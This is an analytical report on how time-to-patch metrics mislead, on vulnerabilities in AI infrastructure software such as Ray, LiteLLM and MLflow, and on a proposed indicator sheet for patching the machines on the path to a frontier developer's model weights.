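Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, estimates in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that the mean time to exploit was −7 days in 2025, meaning that the first known attack came, on average, a week before the patch. In 2018, it came an average of 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

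A negative average can make patching look futile, since even a company that installed every patch instantly would seem to be a week late. But the average combines zero-days with flaws that attackers started using only after the patch. Suppose attackers first exploited ten flaws on these days, counted from each patch:

−120, −40, −10, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 27, 35

The mean time from patch to first attack is −7 days, but the median is 3.5 days. Attackers exploited seven of the ten flaws only after the patch, so instant patching would have come before the first attack in those seven cases. A 3-day policy would have done so in five cases, and a 30-day policy in one. If investigators discovered that the earliest attack began 240 days before the patch instead of 120, the mean would fall to −19 days, but each policy would still come before the first attack in the same number of cases.

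Kutscher writes that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch is available, which limits what patching can do. But zero-days are probably still a minority of exploited flaws, since VulnCheck found attacks on or before the day of publication for only 23% of the flaws it recently added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities.

The *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* from Rapid7, another security vendor, reports that the median time until CISA listed a flaw fell from 8.5 days to 5, while the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. The choice of average therefore matters a lot. These figures aren't comparable with Mandiant's, because they measure the time to CISA's listing instead of the time to the first attack.

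Time to exploit is also measured only up to the first known attack on anyone, and most companies are not the first victim. At least two groups used ToolShell, an attack on Microsoft's SharePoint Server, before a patch existed, and Help Net Security reports that three more used it afterwards. The time to exploit was therefore negative, but prompt patching could still have kept out the three later groups.

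Attackers also keep using flaws for years. Verizon found that attackers had exploited, during the previous year, 65% of the more than 1,500 flaws in CISA's catalog, according to CyberScoop. That is nearly 1,000 flaws, about four times as many as CISA added in 2025, so most must have been in the catalog already. A company therefore still has good reason to patch a flaw months after the first attack.

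### Faster exploits for patched flaws

Working out a flaw from its patch used to be slow work for specialists. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a 2026 post about flaws that already have a patch (n-days), cites a 2020 Mandiant analysis of 25 n-days. Sixteen of them took a month or more to exploit, so a company with a 30-day patching policy would have fixed those in time.

AI has made exploit development much faster. According to Digital Today, researchers found that a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model could turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. A real attack takes longer because attackers must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, but these steps may be getting faster too. In November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) reported that attackers were shifting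 to autonomous attacks, though it also promotes the company's AI security product.

Google's September study suggests that faster exploitation is already affecting companies. It counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, or about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 11 a month. Google attributes the increase to the rapid exploitation of dangerous flaws, not to a large number of new zero-days.

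It is less clear how much of the rise is due to AI. Google says only that attackers may find it easier or more efficient to use AI to analyse patches and public attack code than to discover new flaws. Attackers also had more flaws to choose from, because monthly disclosures more than doubled between January and August.

If exploits for patched flaws keep appearing sooner, long patch deadlines will lose most of their value. Suppose AI cuts each of the seven positive times in the example to a tenth, to between 0.1 and 3.5 days. Instant patching would still prevent all seven attacks, but a 3-day policy would prevent only one and a 30-day policy none. A company that cut its time to patch from 30 days to 15 would halve its metric but prevent none of these first attacks.

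AI may also shorten the time that open-source developers can keep a flaw secret while they prepare a patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough description before the patch was public. This is one developer's experience, and someone who knew the software less well might have had more trouble. But if attackers can do the same, companies that use the software will have no patch to install when the attacks begin.

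### Update delays and state-linked attackers

*Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) examines how much update delays matter against advanced persistent threats, skilled groups that often have links to governments. Its database, built from more than 500 public reports, covers 86 groups and 352 campaigns between 2008 and early 2020. The attackers exploited at least one software flaw in 162 of the campaigns, and in 119 of those they used only flaws that were already public.

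They then simulated a company that used Microsoft Office, the Java runtime, and Adobe's Acrobat Reader, Flash Player and Air, all common programs. For each update policy, they checked month by month whether the company would have had a version that a campaign could exploit. These five programs covered about 72 campaigns, or 44% of those that used software flaws.

| Policy | Updates installed | Campaigns that could succeed |
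|---|---|---|
| Every update, immediately | 360 | 22–58% |
| Every update, one month late | 357 | 58–64% |
| Every update, three months late | 350 | 72–75% |
| Every update, seven months late | 337 | 86–88% |
| Only to replace a version with a published flaw, one month late | 44 | 61–67% |

The results are ranges because most reports give only the month of an attack. The lower figure applies if the company updated before any attack in the same month, and the higher figure applies if it updated afterward.

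Di Tizio and colleagues report that waiting a month multiplies the odds of compromise by 4.9. Odds are the chance of compromise divided by the chance of avoiding it. The increase corresponds to a rise in probability from 22% to 58%, so compromise becomes 2.6 times as likely, not 4.9 times.

Even the increase from 22% to 58% depends on the optimistic assumption that updates came before attacks within each month. If attacks came first, a company that updated immediately did no better than a company that waited a month did under the optimistic assumption. The study is therefore good evidence that delays of several months are dangerous, but it cannot show how much a company gains by patching in 3 days instead of 30.

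The last row of the table shows that most updates did little for security. A company that updated only after a flaw in its current version became public installed about 12% as many updates and had nearly the same risk. This supports counting updates that fix known flaws separately from routine ones.

The percentages describe possible break-ins, not actual ones. Di Tizio and colleagues assume that every campaign targets the company and that attackers who have an exploit can use it until the study ends. They also rely on public reports, which leave out campaigns nobody noticed. The five programs run mostly on office computers, so the results may not apply to servers. The data end in 2020, before AI sped up exploit development, so a one-month delay is probably more dangerous now.

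The simulation also excludes attacks without a known software flaw, which made up 190 of the 352 campaigns. Most of these used spear phishing, deceptive messages written for particular people. If the five programs are typical, about 46 of every 100 campaigns exploit a flaw, and updating would not stop the other 54. Of those 46, 27 to 29 could still succeed if updates were a month late, and 10 to 27 could if updates were immediate.

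### Do slow patchers have more breaches?

Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* matched the insurance broker's records with Bitsight's security ratings for 12,000 organisations, covering nearly 16,000 company-years from 2018 to 2021. The incident rate was 2.35% a year, counting only attacks that led to an insurance claim or notification.

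Fourteen of Bitsight's measures correlated significantly with incidents, and "patching cadence" correlated most strongly. Across the 13 specific measures, the risk for poorly graded companies peaked at two to five times that of companies with an A grade.

Marsh McLennan used ratings from the start of each year, so later incidents could not have lowered them. It also did not give Bitsight, which sells the ratings, access to its incident data. But the study cannot separate the effect of a backlog from that of slow patching, because patching cadence combines the number of vulnerable systems with the speed of repair. Marsh McLennan also describes no adjustment for company size or industry, either of which could affect both patching and attacks.

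A harder problem is that companies that patch quickly probably do other things well. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) contains an example. According to Risk Academy's *Cyber incident response planning a key control in reducing cyber risk*, companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident, though such planning mainly covers what happens after attackers get in. Rehearsals may stop a small break-in from becoming an expensive one, but careful companies are also more likely to hold them, and the same could be true of fast patching.

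Patching was not among the four most effective controls in Marsh McLennan's 2025 ranking, but it may still reduce breaches. According to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk*, the share of organisations with a target time for critical patches rose from 53% to 89% between 2023 and 2025. When nearly every company has a target, whether a company has one is a poor guide to its risk. It is more useful to check whether companies meet a specific target, as Marsh McLennan did in an earlier analysis of whether they fixed flaws with CVSS scores of 7.0 to 8.9 within seven days.

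Researchers have predicted breaches without measuring patch speed. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues built a machine-learning model that used 258 externally visible features of organisations' networks, covering misconfigured servers, network size, and spam, phishing and scanning traffic coming from the network. They trained it on incidents from 2013 and early 2014 and tested it on later ones. It identified 90% of the organisations with reported incidents and wrongly flagged 10% of the others.

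Among the misconfigurations, the share of websites with untrusted security certificates best predicted breaches. A bad certificate does not usually let an attacker in, but Liu and colleagues suggest that it reflects poor management of web systems. Slow patching may predict breaches partly because it also reflects poor management. If so, a company that speeds up its patching and changes nothing else will reduce its risk by less than the correlation implies.

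The study also somewhat supports measuring speed. How long malicious traffic lasted and how often it returned were better predictors than how much there was, which suggests that organisations that clean up problems slowly are at greater risk.

The predictions would be less useful to a single company than the 90% figure suggests. If 100 of 10,000 organisations have an incident, the model correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 990 others, so only 8% of its warnings are right. Liu and colleagues also say their method is not meant to predict highly targeted attacks with geopolitical motives.

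The weakest evidence comes from a survey of more than 900 security practitioners and managers, described in *Only 9% of Organizations Patch Critical Vulnerabilities in 24 Hours* (Alger, 2026). Of the organisations that patched within 24 hours, 77% reported a breach through a known vulnerability, compared with 97% of those that took four to seven days.

The result is in the same direction as the other studies, but both patch speed and breaches were self-reported. Only 9% of respondents, about 80 people, patched within 24 hours. Both breach rates are also far above the 2.35% a year in Marsh McLennan's data, so respondents were probably counting much smaller events. Even if the figures are accurate, other differences between the companies could explain the correlation.

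### WannaCry and MOVEit

In May 2017, the ransomware WannaCry spread automatically between Windows computers, encrypting files and demanding payment. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited 59 days earlier, so a company that patched all its computers within 30 days would have been safe from this attack. The flaw may still count as a zero-day, because Equation, a hacking group that researchers link to the US National Security Agency, reportedly used it before the patch existed. That would make the time to exploit negative, even though companies had about two months to install the patch before WannaCry.

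Companies had no chance to patch before the MOVEit attacks began in 2023. The criminal group Cl0p used a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a program for exchanging files, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. The attacks began around 27 May, and the supplier, Progress Software, released a patch on 31 May. A company could have installed the patch within an hour and reported an excellent time to patch, even though its files had already been stolen. Patching stopped later attackers from using the flaw, but only other precautions, such as deleting old files from the server, could have limited the original theft.

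Most breaches do not begin with a software flaw. In Verizon's study of more than 22,000 breaches, 31% of those with a known first step began with exploitation, up from 20% a year earlier. Kutscher reports a similar share, 32%, for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. Another 11% of those intrusions began with voice phishing, in which attackers deceive people over the phone, and 6% with email phishing.

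Perfect patching could therefore have directly prevented at most about a third of these breaches, and fewer once zero-days are excluded. The limit is approximate because another 10% of Mandiant's cases began with access from an earlier compromise, which may have started with an unpatched flaw. Some attackers would also have switched to another method if patching had blocked the first.

Verizon's figure rose in the same year as its reported median time to patch. Slower patching may have contributed, but so may faster exploits or a change in attackers' methods, and two years of data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

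Time to patch is most informative about attackers who use public flaws against anyone who has not fixed them, as WannaCry did. It is also relevant to many state-linked groups, since most of their campaigns that exploited software used only public flaws. For both kinds of attacker, the useful measure is how many machines are still vulnerable when exploits become available, which may now be within hours. Time to patch does not measure exposure to a group that saves a zero-day for one valuable target, or to someone who logs in with a stolen password.

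## What is different about AI infrastructure

Time to patch is meaningful only if a patch exists and works and the company can find every machine that needs it. AI software often doesn't meet these conditions. Much of it began as tools for local experiments, and Wang and colleagues warn that many frameworks lack adequate access controls when companies put them on the internet.

### Flaws without a working patch

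Ray, an open-source framework from Anyscale, spreads AI workloads across many machines. In 2023, researchers reported that anyone who could reach a Ray cluster over the network could run code on it without logging in. The issue was listed as CVE-2023-48022, but Anyscale disputed that it was a vulnerability because it tells users in Ray's documentation to run Ray only inside a tightly controlled network. Companies using Ray therefore had a listed CVE with no patch to install.

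Anyscale has a point, since Ray is designed to run submitted code, and a company that followed the documentation was not exposed to strangers. But many users did not follow it. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* describes ShadowRay, a campaign against exposed Ray clusters in which attackers scanned more than 230,000 servers. They mined cryptocurrency on the servers they broke into and stole credentials, source code and models. The article does not indicate that they took a frontier developer's weights.

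A disputed flaw can drop out of most patching metrics. Mean time to remediate omits it because nobody closes it, and a count of overdue patches omits it because no patch is due. CISA's catalog accepts only flaws with a clear remedy, and the disputed Ray flaw is missing from the eleven AI-related entries that the security company Expel found there in August 2026. A company can still track the flaw by counting it as open on every Ray cluster until somebody confirms that only authorised users can reach that cluster.

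Sometimes a patch does not fully work. In 2024, the security company Wiz found a flaw, CVE-2024-0132, in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which lets programs inside containers use GPUs. The flaw let a malicious container reach the files of the machine it ran on, which is especially serious on servers that several teams or customers share. NVIDIA released an incomplete fix in September 2024 and a second fix in February 2025 under a new number, CVE-2025-23359.

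If a company installed each fix three days after its release, its records would show two repairs with a mean time of three days. But containers could have reached the machine's files for about 140 days after the first disclosure. A scanner that only checks version numbers would have reported the first repair as complete. To correct the record, the company would have to reopen the first instance and close it on the date of the second fix.

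### One mistake in several projects

In November 2025, the security company Oligo described ShadowMQ, its name for a group of related flaws in inference servers. The affected servers handled incoming data unsafely, so someone who could reach the right connection could run code on them. Oligo traced the pattern from Meta's Llama Stack to other projects, including vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, and found that developers had sometimes copied code from one project to another.

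Products that share code normally share a CVE number, but Llama Stack, vLLM and TensorRT-LLM each had their own copy of the flawed code, and each copy needed its own fix. The flaw became public in Llama Stack in October 2024 as CVE-2024-50050, and in vLLM and TensorRT-LLM about six months later as CVE-2025-30165 and CVE-2025-23254. A company that ran all three and patched each within a week of its disclosure could report a time to patch of seven days. But an attacker who had studied the first flaw could have spent those six months looking for the same mistake in the other two.

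Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, studied how often such mistakes recur. They collected 688 AI infrastructure projects and 251 public vulnerabilities, 232 of which had enough published detail to compare. The most common patterns to appear in several projects included these:

| Kind of flaw | Vulnerabilities | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Requests can exhaust a model server's resources | 16 | 4 |
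| Users can get around access checks | 13 | 4 |
| The server fetches an address that an attacker chooses | 11 | 7 |
| Loading an untrusted model file can run code | 9 | 5 |

These four patterns account for 49 of the 232 vulnerabilities, or 21%. The study does not show how many came from copied code, since developers building similar features can make the same mistake independently. The 251 vulnerabilities come from only 18 projects. The other projects may have fewer flaws, but many are new, and researchers may not have examined them closely. Developers created 262 of the projects in 2025, up from 124 in 2023.

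Dong and colleagues then built a program that uses AI agents to search other projects for variants of a known flaw. Starting from eight known flaws, it searched 20 projects and reported 31 candidates, 24 of which were real. The search and a separate case study together found more than 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities. When the paper appeared, developers had acknowledged 11 of them and only four had CVE numbers, so a backlog count based on CVEs would have missed most of them.

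Attackers can run the same kind of search. So when a flaw becomes public in one inference server, a company has reason to check its others immediately, including in-house ones, without waiting for more CVE numbers.

### Late listings, late numbers and missing scanner checks

A second Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, was public for about nine months before CISA listed it. It lets a malicious web page run code on the computer of a developer who is using Ray. According to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026), the flaw became public in November 2025 with a CVSS version 4.0 score of 9.4, and Ray 2.52.0 fixes it. CISA confirmed attacks and added the flaw to its catalog on 17 August 2026, with a three-day deadline for federal agencies.

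In this case, the CVSS score was the earlier warning. A company with a rule to patch every critical flaw within a month would have fixed the one in Ray well before CISA listed it.

In August 2026, attackers also exploited a flaw in MLflow, an open-source platform for tracking experiments and managing models. According to Cyber Daily, the flaw became public on 2 August but received its CVE number, CVE-2026-64849, only on 17 August. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* reports that attacks began within hours of the number's assignment. The time to exploit was therefore 15 days when measured from disclosure, but less than a day when measured from the assignment of the CVE number. A company whose scanner recognises flaws only by CVE number had almost no time to respond, though it could have had two weeks if it had read the supplier's notice.

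Scanners can also miss AI software after a flaw has a CVE number. Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026) warns that Ray may be hard to find because people often install it as a Python package inside an AI environment. A scanner built to find conventional applications may not check those environments or the containers where Ray runs.

Expel examined whether three large scanner vendors, Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7, had published checks for the riskiest flaws in ten AI products. Overall coverage was 60%, ranging from 100% for Langflow to 22% for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. These percentages come from small samples. The Hugging Face figure, for example, represents two of nine possible checks, for three flaws across three scanners. Expel also looked at only one family of Tenable's checks, and Tenable covers AI software in others, so the true coverage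 is probably higher.

For the AI-related flaws in CISA's catalog, coverage was 94%. Expel thinks publicity about attacks prompts vendors to add checks. If so, a company that measures time to patch from first detection may report its shortest times for the flaws it found too late. Suppose its scanner gains a check for the second Ray flaw on 18 August 2026 and staff install the fix on 20 August. The company would report a time to patch of two days, even though the flaw had been public for nine months.

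### Gateways and trackers hold keys to other systems

Attackers exploited a flaw in MLflow to steal cloud credentials and other secrets. CISA gave federal agencies two weeks to fix it, which looks lenient for a flaw that exposes cloud credentials. Its rules set that deadline for an exposed machine only if the attack cannot be reliably automated and gives attackers only partial control.

LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, poses a similar danger because it can store a company's keys for many model providers. Microsoft thinks the attackers in the gateway break-in it investigated probably combined two flaws. One was in LiteLLM and normally required a login to exploit. The other was in Starlette, a web framework LiteLLM uses, and could weaken the login check. A backlog lists these flaws as two unrelated instances.

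New flaws in LiteLLM keep appearing. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reported two more in October. Updating automatically is also risky, because attackers published malicious LiteLLM packages the same month (Arghire, 2026, *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*).

Some gateways are open to strangers even with every patch installed. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan by Wiz of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the internet, nearly one in ten of which accepted a default administrator key or required no login. A default key is a configuration mistake that usually has no CVE number or patch, so it does not appear in a backlog of CVEs. It also makes severity scores misleading, because CVSS gives a lower score to a flaw that requires a login, even though anyone can log in with the default key.

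A compromised gateway counts as one instance, however many systems its keys open. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* advises security teams to review every credential, connection and service that a compromised gateway could reach. Suppose a gateway holds keys to 12 systems, and staff patch it after one day but take nine days to replace the last key. The time to patch is one day, but the attackers had a working key for up to nine days. A company could record the date when it replaced the last exposed credential alongside the patch date.

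Investigators cannot always link a break-in to a specific vulnerability. Microsoft could not say which vulnerability, if any, let attackers run code on the document-retrieval platform it examined. Without that link, a company cannot check whether a faster patch would have prevented the attack.

### Suppliers, projects and operators

There is more public data on how fast suppliers fix flaws in AI-related software than on how fast companies install the fixes. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) covers 890 vulnerabilities in packages used by 52 open-source language-model projects. Suppliers fixed 68.9% of them before disclosure and 28% afterwards, and left 3.1% unfixed. For those fixed after disclosure, the median delay was 25 days overall and 15 days for critical flaws.

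The 25-day figure therefore covers only about 249 of the 890 flaws. About 83% of all 890 had a fix within 25 days of disclosure. Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier study of Python packages in general, in which suppliers fixed 41% of flaws only after disclosure. By that measure, suppliers of the packages behind language models do not look slow to fix flaws.

However, three packages account for 632 of the 890 vulnerabilities in the sample. Two of them, Django and Ansible, are general-purpose software, and the third, TensorFlow, is a machine-learning framework. Based on Liu and colleagues' percentages, about 115 of the 249 late fixes were for low-severity flaws. A single TensorFlow release fixed 117 low-severity flaws, so the 25-day median could largely reflect that release.

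After a supplier fixes a package, each project that uses it has to adopt the new version. Liu and colleagues found that this took a median of 11 days and a maximum of 502. They could time only completed updates, so the median omits projects that never updated, much as mean time to remediate omits open instances. Only 9 of the 52 projects had any completed changes related to vulnerabilities. Of the 33 projects that listed which package versions they accepted, 25 accepted at least one vulnerable version.

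| Step | Median in the study | What the median leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier releases a fix | 25 days after disclosure | Flaws fixed before disclosure or never fixed |
| Open-source project adopts it | 11 days after release | Projects that did not update |
| Operator installs it on running machines | Not measured | |

The first two medians describe different sets of flaws, so adding them to get 36 days would be a mistake. Neither measures when a company that runs the software had a working fix. An AI developer's installation time may be much longer or shorter, and outsiders usually cannot observe it.

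In a snapshot of the public internet, Wang and colleagues found 63,243 live AI services. They inferred from version numbers that 28,870 of these services, or 45.6%, had at least one known, unpatched flaw that attackers could exploit remotely. Some services had several, for a total of 133,411 instances. About 22% of these instances threatened the secrecy or integrity of model files. The 35.5% that Wang and colleagues report is a share of only the 81,294 instances that affected important resources.

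The snapshot shows that vulnerable AI services are common, but not whether their owners were a day or two years late in patching them. Three popular programs, Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify, account for 91.6% of the vulnerable services. All three can run on a single server, so the result is weak evidence about a frontier developer with a security team and a private network.

### Why clusters are slow to patch

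A large training job can run on thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange results, so stopping one machine may stop the whole job. The job periodically saves its state in a checkpoint and can restart from there, but it loses any work done since the last one. With hourly checkpoints, an unplanned stop loses half an hour of work on average, while a planned stop just after a checkpoint loses almost none.

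Compatibility is another obstacle to patching. A GPU driver has to work with the kernel below it and the libraries above it, and those libraries have to work with the training framework. A kernel patch may therefore require rebuilding the driver and retesting. Teams often fix the exact version of each package to keep results reproducible, but this also keeps any flaws in that version until somebody changes it. In Liu and colleagues' data, 19.8% of exact version requirements pointed to a vulnerable version, and 28.5% of flexible requirements allowed one.

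Firmware adds further delay because a fix for an accelerator or management controller may have to come through the server's manufacturer. Staff usually have to move work off the machine before installing the fix, and some updates need a full power cycle. A failed firmware update can leave a machine unusable until a technician repairs it.

The cost of idle time is easier to estimate. Suppose a cluster has 2,000 machines with eight accelerators each, and an accelerator-hour costs $3. Stopping the whole cluster for an hour costs 2,000 × 8 × $3 = $48,000.

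Updating machines in stages can cost as much as updating them all at once, or more. Suppose each of 2,000 machines needs one hour, and staff update 100 a day for 20 days. If the machines run independent jobs, the idle time still costs $48,000, because each machine is idle for one hour. If a single job needs all 2,000 machines and there are no spares, each stage stops the whole cluster for an hour, and the total is 20 × $48,000 = $960,000.

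| Plan | Idle cost, independent jobs | Idle cost, one job on all machines | Machine-days until fixed | Cost if a faulty update disables the first group for a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All machines on day 1 | $48,000 | $48,000 | 2,000 | $1,152,000 |
| 100 machines a day for 20 days | $48,000 | $960,000 | 21,000 | $57,600 |
| 100 machines on day 1, the rest on day 2 | $48,000 | $96,000 | 3,900 | $57,600 |

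The last column assumes that only the updated machines stop. Staging mainly limits the damage from a faulty update, and most of that benefit comes from the first small group. The two-day plan therefore looks best here, unless some faults take longer than a day to appear. Staging makes more sense for inference servers, which have to keep answering requests while some of them restart.

An hour of downtime each month is about 0.14% of the cluster's time. The cost of idle machines alone is therefore a weak reason to leave a known exploited flaw unpatched where valuable weights are stored. Testing and the risk of a faulty update are better reasons for a short delay, and a company can measure both by recording how long each update spends in testing and how often updates fail.

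### Fast attacks on a few flaws

Expel found evidence of exploitation for only 4.2% of the AI-related CVEs it examined, which suggests that AI developers don't need to patch everything immediately. Reports of attacks within hours are compatible with this finding, because they describe how fast attackers move once they choose a flaw rather than how many flaws they choose.

The 4.2% estimate is unreliable, and the true share could be higher or lower. Expel tracked more than 1,250 CVEs in 50 vendors' products, but the percentage comes from 33 of about 770 CVEs in ten products. Expel lists three such flaws for each of nine products and six for Langflow, so the total seems to reflect how many flaws it chose to describe. It also counts published demonstrations and high EPSS scores as evidence, but neither shows that anyone has attacked a real company.

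CISA's catalog is a stricter test. If its eleven AI-related entries are all among Expel's 1,250 CVEs, they make up about 0.9% of that set. For all software, the catalog's roughly 1,800 entries are about 0.6% of the 318,000 CVEs that EPSS scores. By this rough comparison, flaws in AI software are about as likely as other flaws to be listed in the catalog, or slightly more likely.

The number is growing quickly. CISA added ten of the eleven flaws in 2026, and six of the eleven are in Langflow. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA added another group to the catalog in early September, soon after Expel's count, including flaws in LiteLLM, Kestra and Starlette.

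Stopping a whole cluster for every AI-related CVE would be wasteful. At $48,000 an hour, 100 separate one-hour stops would cost $4.8 million, or $1.2 million per exploited flaw if attackers exploited four of the 100. A company would normally combine updates, and many of these flaws do not require stopping the cluster. Gateways, experiment trackers and application builders usually run on ordinary servers that staff can update without interrupting a training job.

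Most of the AI software that attackers are known to have exploited quickly is of this kind. A company can therefore patch or disconnect its exposed gateways and trackers within hours, and take longer to test driver and firmware updates for machines outsiders cannot reach. Ray is an exception because it is a known target and can also control the jobs on a training cluster. If staff cannot update Ray without stopping a job, they can restrict access on the first day and install the patch at the next checkpoint. The instance stays in the backlog until it is patched.

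## Choosing indicators and thresholds for a frontier AI developer

A developer that wants its gateways patched within hours and its clusters soon afterwards has to set deadlines and track whether staff meet them. Customers, investors and governments might also want to see the results.

### What developers disclose and what RAND recommends

An appendix on model weight security in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists ten "notable" controls. They include limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, a second employee's approval for access to weights, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. None of the ten concerns patching, and the appendix gives no figures for vulnerability backlog or time to patch. This does not show that Anthropic patches slowly or keeps no such figures. Anthropic says it has tried to align its security broadly with standards such as ISO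 27001, which covers vulnerability management but sets no deadline for fixes.

Anthropic has disclosed how fast it responded to one incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. They took no model weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outsider in April 2026, but the route had been open for several weeks. A company that measures response time from detection would record only the 90 minutes.

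US securities rules do not require companies to disclose vulnerability backlogs or patch times either. Since 2023, listed companies have had to describe how they manage cybersecurity risk and report serious incidents. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk factors in Anthropic's October filing run to about 69,800 words, over four times as many as in Meta's. Even a filing that long need not include patching figures, because risk factors warn investors about what could go wrong and do not have to measure how well the company prevents it.

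*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers a developer should be able to stop, and gives example deadlines for updates at the lowest three.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Deadline for updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Two weeks, or a month if the update is difficult or risky |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | 7 days on personal devices, 21 days on production systems |
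| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | For critical updates, 2 days on personal devices and 7 on production systems |

At levels 2 and 3, a machine that misses its deadline loses access, and the rule covers firmware too. Level 4 is meant to defend against leading state-sponsored groups. At this level, RAND keeps the deadlines from the lower levels and mostly adds other protections, such as simpler devices, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four independent layers of security.

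RAND presents these levels as a starting point for security teams rather than a standard. It published them before AI tools could turn a patch into a working exploit within hours, so a seven-day deadline now gives less protection than it did in 2024. For flaws that attackers are already using, CISA's three-day deadline is a better model.

### An indicator sheet for the path to the weights

Souppaya and Scarfone's NIST guide on patching, SP 800-40, advises companies to divide their machines into maintenance groups. Each group needs plans for routine patches, emergency patches, emergency mitigations and machines that staff cannot patch. The 2008 edition of SP 800-55, NIST's guide to security measurement, has a template that lists each measure's formula, target and data source, and the person responsible for the measure.

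For an AI developer, the most important group is the machines that store or load weights and any others that could help an attacker reach the weights, such as job schedulers, management controllers, gateways that hold credentials, and the laptops of engineers with access.

Reporting this group of machines separately keeps its problems from disappearing in a company-wide total. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* cites an analysis of more than 60 million security exposures by XM Cyber and Cyentia. About 75% of the exposures were dead ends for an attacker trying to reach critical systems, and only 2% were at points that many attack routes share. A developer may define the group too narrowly and leave out the machine that attackers use, but it can correct the list whenever testers find a new route to the weights.

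The sheet below has five indicators. A flaw is "high-risk" if attackers are known to use it, or if it can give them control of a machine or access to the weights, whatever its CVSS score.

| Indicator | Definition | Data source |
|---|---|---|
| Scan coverage | Share of known machines that the scanner logged in to in the past week | Scanner logs; inventory checked against cloud bills and network logs |
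| Exploited flaws past deadline | Instances with no working fix more than three days after a catalog of exploited flaws listed the CVE | CISA's catalog and at least one other; scanner results |
| Oldest exposed instance | Days since disclosure of the oldest high-risk flaw still open on a machine outsiders can reach, including accepted risks | Scans from inside and outside; register of exceptions |
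| Survival at days 7 and 21 | Share of high-risk instances still open that long after the patch came out | Patch release dates; verified fixes |
| Verified mitigations | Of the high-risk instances with no working patch, the share whose mitigation passed a test in the past week | Supplier notices; test results |

The thresholds are illustrative:

| Indicator | Amber | Red | Owner | Action at red |
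|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan coverage | Below 99% | Below 97% | Head of infrastructure | Block unscanned machines from weight storage |
| Exploited flaws past deadline | 1 or more | 5 or more, or any a week overdue | Head of security | Isolate the machines the same day |
| Oldest exposed instance | Over 7 days | Over 14 days | Head of the team that runs the service | Take the service off the internet |
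| Survival | Over 10% at day 7 or 2% at day 21 | Over 25% at day 7 or 5% at day 21 | Head of infrastructure | Postpone other changes and give the time to patching |
| Verified mitigations | Below 100% | Below 90% | Head of security testing | Disconnect machines without a working mitigation |

When an indicator turns amber, the owner has a day to explain why and say when the amber status will end. The survival measure uses days 7 and 21 because those are RAND's deadlines for production systems.

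A developer can test its thresholds on the past year's data before adopting them. If an indicator would have been red every month, managers may learn to ignore it. Raising the threshold is still the wrong response if attackers could have used the unpatched flaws. It may be better to apply the threshold to the worst machines first and add the others as staff catch up.

Tenable argues that coverage deserves more attention than speed. Its analysis of customer data found that breadth of monitoring predicted risk better than patch speed did. Tenable sells monitoring and does not say how large the difference was. Its argument is still sound to a point, because the other four indicators can't be more accurate than the list of machines they are calculated from.

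### One month on the sheet

Suppose a developer has 5,000 machines on the path to its weights. On 1 June, suppliers release patches for several high-risk flaws that affect them, which creates 1,000 instances. Staff fix 700 after 2 days, 150 after 5 days and 80 after 10 days. The other 70 are still open on 30 June.

The mean time to remediate is (700 × 2 + 150 × 5 + 80 × 10) / 930 = 3.2 days. If the target is seven days, the board sees a good month. The sheet gives a different picture:

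| Indicator | Reading on 30 June | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Scan coverage | 4,920 of 5,000 (98.4%) | Amber |
| Exploited flaws past deadline | 12, all 17 days overdue | Red |
| Oldest exposed instance | 103 days | Red |
| Survival | 15% at day 7, 7% at day 21 | Red |
| Verified mitigations | 46 of 50 (92%) | Amber |

Of the 70 open instances, 58 are on a training cluster whose managers are waiting for a run to finish. The other 12 are on gateways that hold credentials for the weight storage. CISA listed the gateway flaw on 10 June, so the deadline was 13 June. The 103-day-old instance is on a remote-access server, where a manager accepted the risk in March and nobody has looked at it since. The 80 unscanned machines belong to a rented cluster.

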